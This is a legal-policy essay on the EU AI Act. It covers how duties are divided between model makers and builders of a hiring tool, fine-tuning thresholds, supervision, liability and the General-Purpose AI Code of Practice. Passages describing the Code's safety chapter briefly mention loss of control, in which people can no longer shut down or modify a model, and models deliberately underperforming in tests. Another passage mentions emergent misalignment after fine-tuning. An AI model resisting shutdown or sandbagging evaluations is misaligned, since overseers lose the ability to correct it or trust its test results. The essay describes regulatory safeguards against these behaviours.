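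High scores would still not prove that a model makes an attack more likely. To show that, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with and without the model. For ESM3, they could give scientists a harmless protein-design task and measure how much time the model saves and how often the designs work in the laboratory.

The Joint Research Centre's 2025 study of safety benchmarks describes them as still in development for all four dangers named in the Code of Practice. It recommends that regulators reserve the costly ones for models that have already passed a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk fields. That would save money, but it would leave models below the threshold largely untested. To check whether the threshold is in the right place, regulators would also need to test a random sample of those models.

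## Who is responsible when a general-purpose model becomes part of a product

Suppose a software company pays for access to another firm's language model and uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the program and uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. The program is a high-risk system because Annex III covers recruitment. It remains high-risk even if a manager at the supermarket reads the ranking but makes her own decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final one.

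### What the three companies owe

The tool company is the provider, so it has to meet all the high-risk requirements and assess its own product, even though another firm made the most important component.

The supermarket is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its duties. It must follow the tool company's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell its staff and their representatives before introducing the tool at work, and tell applicants that it is using one. Unlike a city council hiring clerks, a private supermarket does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

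Under Article 53(1)(b), the model maker must give the tool company documentation about the model's capabilities and limits. Under Article 25(4), the two companies must also agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the tool company needs to comply fully. The original list of suppliers in Article 25(4) did not mention models by name. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list and made a breach of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine.

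The Commission alone enforces Article 53, while national authorities enforce Article 25 for a tool like this one. If the model maker refuses to hand over what the tool company needs, the Commission and the national authorities could apparently both fine it. Article 53's documentation duty already applies, while Article 25 starts to apply with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

Open-source models fit this arrangement badly. Their makers need not supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. But the open-source exception in Article 25(4) expressly excludes general-purpose models, so the written agreement is still required. It is hard to see what a model maker could usefully agree with thousands of companies that have downloaded its weights without contacting it.

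### What the tool company cannot prove alone

The tool company can learn a lot without help. For example, it can copy 1,000 real applications from men, replace the names with women's, and compare the scores. If the copies score lower, the company has a problem to fix, whatever the cause.

Article 10 sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". It is unclear whether this includes a system whose builder bought a finished model and did no training itself. If it does, the builder must ensure that a vast collection of web pages it has never seen meets those standards. Otherwise, Article 10 covers only the data used for testing. The model maker must document how it looked for biases in its training data, but that documentation goes to the authorities on request, and no rule in Chapter V requires the data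 to be representative.

Article 15 requires protection against attackers who plant misleading material in training data. A company that builds a tool on another company's model can protect its own data, but only the model maker can check the data used to train the model.

The model maker may also replace the model with a newer version, and a tool that treated men and women equally before the update may not do so afterwards. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that AI systems change frequently. The tool company can cover planned changes in its original assessment, but not an update it learns about later. Its best protection is a contract that lets it keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one, but a small company may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

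### Where the model ends and the system begins

All this assumes that one can tell the model from the system around it. The Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. Most of the definitions in laws and standards go back to work by the OECD, and the researchers think this work made the confusion between models and systems worse as it evolved.

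In their own definition for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On this definition, the instruction "rank these candidates for a cashier's job" and a filter that removes names from applications are both part of the hiring system. If the tool company trains the model further on old applications, it changes the parameters and therefore the model.

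Sun and colleagues describe three disputes in which the line mattered:

- In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components they had added brought out the behaviour.
- In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used in training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.
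- Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces.

The definition would help an authority decide which part a company has changed, but it helps less with deciding who caused a harm. Suppose the model has picked up a faint association between women and part-time work, and the tool company instructs it to favour applicants who are "fully available". Neither the association nor the instruction would necessarily produce an unfair ranking on its own. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, treats every output as the joint product of the model's developer and whoever customised it, which seems closer to the truth.

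### When the tool company changes the model

Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. The tool company might use 100,000 old applications and the decisions that followed. Fine-tuning does not change the company's position under the high-risk rules, since it is already the provider of the system, but the company may also become the provider of a general-purpose model.

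Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations. Recital 109 limits the new provider's duties to the modification, so the company mainly has to document what it changed.

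The tool company would have to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used, to reach the threshold of a third of the model's original training computation. At 2,000 tokens per application, that is 2.6 billion applications. Training on the 100,000 applications it actually has would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one 26,000th of the threshold. In practice, the rule exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a large model.

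Hacker and Holweg discuss the threshold as it stood in the consultation draft. They like its clarity but object that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. In emergent misalignment, for example, a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in ways nobody intended. They also give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the original developer had no part in the change. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to assess the new danger.

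They propose a test that combines computation with "consequence scanning", a method based on the way engineers look for possible failures in a machine:

1. If the modification uses at least a third of the original computation, the company becomes a provider.
2. If it uses less, the company lists what could go wrong because of the change. A major new risk makes it a provider anyway.
3. A significant change in systemic risk brings in Article 55. A change in other risks brings in only Articles 53 and 54.

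Under this test, a company would not normally become a provider by connecting a model to an ordinary company archive, but it could become one by fine-tuning the model on biased data.

The test would achieve little for the hiring tool. If the old applications reflect managers' preference for men, the scan should detect that bias, and the tool company would become a model provider. It would then have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. None of these would make the ranking fairer, and the high-risk rules already require the company to look for bias. The test is more useful for the hate-speech chatbot, where Article 55 would require someone to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

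It also depends on a company scanning honestly for risks it would rather not find. Hacker and Holweg themselves advise firms to arrange their roles and contracts to minimise the chance of becoming providers. An authority can check a computation figure against records, but it would have to repeat much of the scan to show that a company had overlooked a risk.

### When the supermarket uses a chatbot instead

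Suppose instead that the supermarket never buys a hiring tool, and someone in its personnel department pastes twenty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five.

Who is responsible depends on how the chatbot's maker has described it. If the maker has not consistently ruled out high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the chatbot as high-risk, so the maker is the provider and the supermarket is a deployer. If the maker has clearly ruled out hiring, the supermarket gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose by using it for hiring, and Article 25 makes the supermarket the provider. Hacker and Holweg think the supermarket becomes the provider immediately, even if a person checks the result and the rest of the recruitment involves no AI.

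The supermarket would then need a risk-management system, a technical file and a conformity assessment for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. It almost certainly could not meet these requirements, so the rule in effect bans the improvised use of chatbots for hiring.

Article 25(2) normally requires a system's original provider to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. By ruling out use in hiring, the chatbot's maker avoids both high-risk status and the duty to help. This leaves responsibility with the supermarket, which knows least about the model. Teichmann's principle of control supports that result,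 because the supermarket chose the use, but his principle of capability counts against it.

Hacker and Holweg consider the rule easy to obey because the Act's AI literacy duty should teach staff which uses are high-risk. Their argument is weaker now that the amended Article 4 expressly does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A store manager who uses a chatbot to save time may not know that she has made her employer a provider.

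AI agents make it harder to identify when someone decided to use a model for a high-risk purpose. A manager might tell an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent might then advertise the job, read the replies and reject half of them, even though the manager never asked for a ranking. The agent's plan, rather than her instruction, introduced the step that makes the use high-risk. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that outside testing bodies can apply for permission to assess, and those bodies do not examine hiring tools.

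The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. They could settle whether one afternoon of use is enough to change a system's purpose, and who is responsible when an agent changes it.

### Who supervises whom

As enacted in 2024, Article 75 let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The article did not exclude national authorities, so they and the AI Office could both have taken action over the same hiring tool. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office's power exclusive. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

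The amendment also extended the power to companies in the same corporate group, so a model maker cannot avoid the AI Office by selling its hiring tool through a subsidiary. National authorities keep four fields even when one company makes both parts:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
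- the administration of justice

Recruitment is not among them. The table shows what this means for the supermarket's options.

| How the supermarket ranks applicants | Provider of the high-risk system | Supervisor of that provider |
|---|---|---|
| A tool built on another firm's model | The tool company | National authority |
| A tool sold by the model maker or its subsidiary | The model maker or subsidiary | AI Office |
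| A chatbot from the model maker, with hiring not ruled out | The chatbot's maker | AI Office |
| The same chatbot, with hiring clearly ruled out | The supermarket | Probably the national authority |

The last row is uncertain because the amendment does not cover a customer that becomes a provider. Its preamble leaves deployers outside the model maker's group to national authorities, which suggests that national authorities would supervise such a customer as well. In the other rows, a national authority supervises the supermarket as a deployer. If the model maker's own tool treats women unfairly, the AI Office investigates the tool and a national authority investigates how the supermarket used it.

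Two tools with the same model, purpose and faults can therefore have different supervisors. This makes sense because, when the model maker sells the tool, one office can examine the training data, the model and the finished product together, and no supplier can blame a customer. The AI Office can inspect business premises, order the company to explain its system and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. But a national authority may know more about local employers and labour law. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, also question the AI Office's independence and capacity, since it is part of the Commission and has no protected budget. The amendment promises it adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure.

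The Act links the national and EU levels in two ways. First, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months. Second, if a national authority cannot finish investigating the independent company's hiring tool because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The second link matters more in the main example, because the company may be unable to answer the authority's questions about the model.

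### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

ChatGPT can search the web, so the Digital Services Act (DSA) is also relevant. If a service is designated as a very large online search engine under that law, its provider has duties beyond those in the AI Act.

OpenAI could then owe three risk assessments for one service: one under the DSA for the search engine, one under Article 55 of the AI Act for the underlying model if it has systemic risk, and one under Article 9 for ChatGPT as a high-risk system if OpenAI did not rule out its use in hiring. Graux and colleagues warn of such simultaneous assessments, especially where a platform or search engine provides a general-purpose model through its service. The three would not fully duplicate each other, since an assessment of how ChatGPT affects elections would not reveal whether it ranks female cashiers lower.

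Designation also affects who supervises ChatGPT. The AI Office is already responsible for most of it because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. National authorities keep four fields under that rule, but the amendment's separate rule for systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine has no exceptions. If OpenAI added a feature that counted as a medical device, a national authority would normally supervise it under the AI Act. Read literally, the amendment would move that supervision to the AI Office if the feature were part of the designated search engine. Who supervises a feature can therefore depend on how much of ChatGPT counts as a search engine, since looking up a candidate online is a search but scoring an uploaded CV is not.

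To coordinate the two laws, the amendment's preamble puts the DSA assessment and audit first, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The authorities should take account of each other's fines so that the total stays proportionate. They need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest search engines, so one of its teams could hold evidence that another is not allowed to use.

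### Who pays for the harm

Supervision can correct the hiring tool, but it does not compensate an applicant who lost a job because of it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped such applicants claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the withdrawal was a hasty attempt at simplification.

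Under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), people can still claim compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data caused by a defective product, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and so endangers workers. An injured mechanic could have a claim against the assistant's manufacturer. The model maker can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, but only if the model itself was defective, and here the fault lies in the manuals.

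Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements could therefore make an injured person's case much easier. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification should decide when this happens, so that every new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the directive. This would make the two laws consistent, but a narrow reading of "provider" would then also reduce the number of companies an injured person could sue under the directive.

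Kaminski and Selbst overlook this directive when they state that no harmonised liability law supports the Act, and their statement is also too broad for hiring. EU equal-treatment law already prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and age, and it requires national law to provide effective remedies. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The supermarket cannot avoid liability by pointing out that a program ranked the applicants.

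Their criticism is right about the companies further up the chain. An applicant's claim against the tool company or the model maker depends largely on national law, which varies. Hacker and Holweg are optimistic about such claims. German law, for instance, allows people to claim damages when someone breaches a law that protects individuals, and they think the AI Act clearly qualifies as such a law. Such claims would indirectly give applicants the redress that the Act does not provide. The argument is plausible but untested for the hiring tool, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

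Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by cause. The original model and the modified one would undergo the same test. If only the modified model produces the harmful result, the company that modified it is liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant share of cases, the original's developer is liable. If both contributed, both may be liable.

Comparing the original model with the modified version works well for some harms, such as a false accusation that appears only after fine-tuning. It is harder to apply to the hiring tool, because the original model does not rank applicants without instructions. The result may depend on how those instructions are worded, and each company will prefer a different wording. The applicant also has no access to either version, and the model maker may have withdrawn the original by the time the case reaches court. The disclosure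 rules in the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have been most useful here.

### What would settle the question

The guidelines on Article 25 could remove much of the legal part of the uncertainty. They would need to clarify whether Article 10 covers the training data of a purchased model, whether an update by the model maker counts as a modification of the tool, and when an employer's use of a chatbot changes its purpose. A final answer would require a ruling from the Court of Justice.

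Before the high-risk rules apply, researchers could test whether the division of duties works in practice. They could ask several companies to prepare a complete technical file for a hiring tool, using only the documents that Article 53 requires the model maker to supply. Independent assessors would mark what was missing. The companies would then try again with the test results and technical access that a good agreement under Article 25(4) might provide. If the second set of files was complete, the Act would mainly need standard contract terms and an authority willing to enforce them. If important gaps remained, builders would have duties they could not fulfil, and the case for putting more of those duties on model makers would be much stronger.

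## How compliance is shown: CE marking and standards, or a code of practice

The company that builds a hiring tool and the company that makes the model inside it must both be able to show that they comply with the Act. The tool company will do this through conformity assessment and CE marking, ideally using harmonised standards. The Act has no such procedure for general-purpose models, so most large model makers use the Code of Practice instead.

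### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The Act left only nine months between its entry into force and the deadline for a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, who wrote it unpaid. Most were computer scientists or researchers in AI governance, and more than half worked outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

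Model makers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants met the experts mainly in large online sessions where few people got to speak. But the experts did not need anyone's agreement and could adopt rules that most participants opposed, whereas the committees that write EU standards must reach consensus.

A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that the third draft of the Code of Practice went beyond the duties in the Act and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. The safety part of that draft contained sixteen commitments and the final chapter has ten, although that does not necessarily mean less work for companies. On 1 August 2025, the day before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board declared the finished Code adequate.

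### The chapters on transparency and copyright

The Code has three chapters. Two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the longest, on safety and security, is for those whose models have systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) combines the two documentation duties of Article 53 in a single form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's licence, design, size, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. A signatory completes it before release and keeps it for at least ten years. Companies that build on the model can ask for the information they need, and the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. Article 53 sets no such deadline, so this helps the builder of a hiring tool. But like Annex XII, the form has no heading for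 test results.

Under the copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers must not get around paywalls, must avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what to leave alone. The signatory must also take technical measures to stop its model from reproducing protected works, and appoint someone to receive complaints. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention a model's outputs, so companies can reasonably argue about whether the Code's measure on outputs goes beyond what the Article requires.

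The AI Office wrote a template, separate from the Code, for the public summary of training data. Every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the Code.

### The safety and security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four short duties of Article 55 into ten commitments and four appendices. In outline, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model against that limit, and explains the result to the AI Office.

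#### Risks that every signatory must assess

Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding flaws in software automatically.
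- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix gives examples, including discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. This only partly answers Hacker and colleagues' criticism that the Code neglects discrimination, because a company that works through the process can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for biological weapons.

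#### The framework and its tiers

The company sets out its approach in a safety and security framework, a standing document that covers all its models with systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in the lowest tier if it provides no more information than a textbook, in the next if it helps a biology student complete a difficult laboratory procedure, and in the highest if it helps untrained people do the same. The framework describes the safeguards each tier requires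 and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now.

Companies have to leave a safety margin. Testers may miss some of a model's capabilities, and users may get around its safeguards, so a company should act before test results reach the limit.

The company still makes the most important choice, which is how much risk to accept. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, and a company may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". Two companies with equally capable models could set different limits and both follow the Code if each could justify its choice. The high-risk rules also leave "acceptable" risk undefined, but legislators expected harmonised standards to supply some of the detail for those rules.

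A signatory must divide responsibility for risk among its managers, and the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The signatory must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

#### Testing and the model report

The company fully assesses the model before release. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and should try whatever a capable attacker would, such as fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

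The company then writes a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view. It also describes the safeguards and their limits, and how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months.

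The company must send the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter version with the main justification at once. It does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The company updates the report when something undermines the reasoning in it, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

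#### Outside evaluators

A signatory must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

One is for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and raise no materially different danger. The reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This suits a small version of an existing model. A new leading model will rarely qualify, because it will usually beat the reference on the benchmarks.

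The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It may then rely on its own tests but must allow for the added uncertainty. This exception seems generous, because a company can make its offer so unattractive that nobody accepts.

After release, the company gives a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against those who test responsibly, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Ordinary product law has no close equivalent.

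#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code sets the following deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Each deadline is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
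| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Listing stolen weights helps fill a gap in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems and to harm that has already happened.

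### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that may never make a model with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement quoted in The Standard's article of the same title, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

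Neither company's position had changed on the September 2026 list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear there either.

Kaplan had a point about some details, such as free access for outside researchers, which the Act does not mention. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and does not explain how, so any useful guide had to add detail. A company that dislikes the result can comply in another way. xAI's choice is more surprising, because it accepted the most demanding chapter and rejected the two lighter ones. Article 56 expressly provides only for the opposite choice, in which makers of models without systemic risk accept just the lighter chapters, but the Commission accepted xAI's signature. xAI must now prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

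The European Commission promises signatories of the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission said that signatories would not necessarily be in breach of their commitments if they had not fully implemented them immediately after signing. It gave the Code's recent publication as the reason, but that reason is weaker now that more than a year has passed.

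Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that other countries could learn from the Code even as many moved away from strict regulation. In *From Code to Compliance* (2025), Soder and Prović thought the Code's success would depend on whether the EU had the political will and the staff to enforce it.

### What following the Code proves in law

A company that follows a harmonised standard has the strongest legal position because it gains a presumption of conformity. But no such standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission appears not to have requested one.

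A company that follows the Code is in a weaker position than one that follows a standard. It may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but the Code's opening section states that following it is not "conclusive evidence", so the Commission can still examine the facts and find a breach. A company that follows neither a standard nor the Code must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. Meta must do this for all its general-purpose models, and xAI must do it for transparency and copyright.

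Signing the Code does not demonstrate compliance if the company fails to keep its commitments. But breaking a commitment is not automatically a breach of the Act, because the fines are for violating the Act's own provisions. If a signatory abandons the safety tiers but controls the risk equally well in another way, it can no longer rely on the Code and has to demonstrate compliance from scratch.

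The 2024 text also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. Lawyers are unsure what that would mean. On one reading, the Code would become the only way to show compliance, even for companies that refused to sign it. The Commission had not used this power when it declared the Code adequate in 2025.

In day-to-day supervision, following the Code may protect a company almost as well as a legal presumption would. The Commission enforces the Act and has declared the Code adequate, so it would find it hard to justify fining a company that had carefully followed it. The difference would matter more in court, since judges do not have to share the Commission's opinion of the Code.

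### The missing standards and the 2026 delay

The legal presumption is also unavailable for high-risk systems, because the standards are not ready. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC to produce them by spring 2025, but the two bodies' joint committee missed the deadline. The law firm Cooley gives the lack of standards as the main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Cobalt adds that the conformity assessment arrangements and the Commission's guidelines were also unfinished in 2026.

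Without standards, the maker of a hiring tool can still assess its own product, but it has to decide what "sufficiently representative" data or an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and an authority could later disagree. Without them, the maker of a face-recognition system cannot assess its own product and must pay a notified body to do it.

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, asking that the high-risk rules start only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The rules would then apply six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for regulated products. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

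| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the delay as partly a way to give companies the standards and guidance before the rules apply. With fixed dates, companies know when they must be ready, but the standards may not be finished by then. If the committee misses the new dates too, the EU will again have to choose between delaying the rules and applying them without agreed measurements.

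The sixteen-month delay also allows many more systems to qualify for an exemption, because most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the amendment makes clear that lawfully marketing a single unit before the rules start is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment.

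The rules for general-purpose models, which were added later, could stay on schedule without a harmonised standard, partly because the Act allowed a code of practice as a temporary substitute. For high-risk systems, the Commission could have written common specifications in place of harmonised standards, but neither was ready.

### The two procedures step by step

The table compares a hiring tool, once the high-risk rules apply, with a new leading model whose maker follows the Code.

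| | Hiring tool | Leading general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | Committees of CEN and CENELEC, by consensus, at the Commission's request | Thirteen experts chosen by the AI Office; each company sets its own risk tiers |
| Who checks before release | The provider | The provider and, unless an exception applies, outside evaluators |
| Who can prevent the release | The provider | The provider |
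| What authorities receive | The technical file, on request | The framework before release; the model report by release, or shortly afterwards |
| Who checks after release | National authorities, or the AI Office if the same company made the model | The AI Office, and researchers with free access |
| What the public sees | CE marking and an entry in an EU database | A summary of the training data; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |

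A hiring tool may get less outside scrutiny under product law than a leading model gets under the Code. Nobody outside the company has to examine a hiring tool before it goes on sale, but outsiders will normally test a leading model whose maker follows the Code. The AI Office also receives the model report automatically, while a national authority may never ask for the hiring tool's file.

Product law is stricter than the Code where it requires a notified body, as it does for lifts. An evaluator under the Code can report that a model is dangerous, but the company makes the final decision.

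The public learns little from either CE marking or the Code. CE marking looks the same on an excellent product and a barely adequate one. The Code's signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information, so a company can comply while outsiders see very little of its reasoning.

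### Private detail inside public law

The hiring tool illustrates Kaminski and Selbst's worry about privately written standards. A committee unknown to most job applicants will largely decide how accurate the tool must be.

The Code avoids part of this problem. Public officials chose its writers, anyone could read the drafts, and the Commission and the representatives of the member states endorsed the result. But it is hard to tell who is responsible for the Code, because the experts wrote it, companies decided whether to sign it, and the authorities approved it without a formal vote by the participants. The experts are not allowed to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. Most importantly, the Code lets each company set its own limit of acceptable risk, whereas a standards committee at least includes people from more than one firm.

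The case for a flexible code is still strong. The experts finished it less than ten months after their opening meeting, while CEN and CENELEC had not completed the standards three years after the Commission requested them. A code is also easier to revise. This one requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods, meaning the forefront of research and practice, so a company cannot keep using an old test after researchers have developed a better one. A detailed standard written in 2023 would probably have been of little use for AI agents.

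The experts finished quickly partly because they left difficult questions open, such as how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release. They may have been right to do so, since nobody had good enough evidence for a common limit. But the Code therefore depends on the AI Office reading the reports critically and rejecting weak justifications. If it does not, Kaminski and Selbst's criticism will apply even more strongly to the Code than to the standards.

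### How well companies' practice matches the Code

No published study seems to have scored companies on all of the Code's measures, but several have examined parts of the Code or similar questions.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. At the time, the companies had no legal duty to comply.

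*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later assessed the quality of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, and drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. Many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

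The criteria do not come from the Code, but the result matters because the Code calls for each company to write the same kind of document. Following a framework proves little if it is too vague to violate. However, the AI Office sees the full version and can ask for further explanation.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published three comparisons that use the Code directly. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on outside evaluators with the practice of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) does the same for release decisions and the division of responsibility, and *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) for the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. All three rely on companies'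 disclosures, so they cannot show whether a company did more in private. They also examine Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that predate the final Code.

The more recent grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) are no better. In one set, no company scores above C-minus and most score D or below. The index concludes that companies are publishing and updating their frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth". The grades reflect the views of the institute's panel and are not findings that anyone has broken the law.

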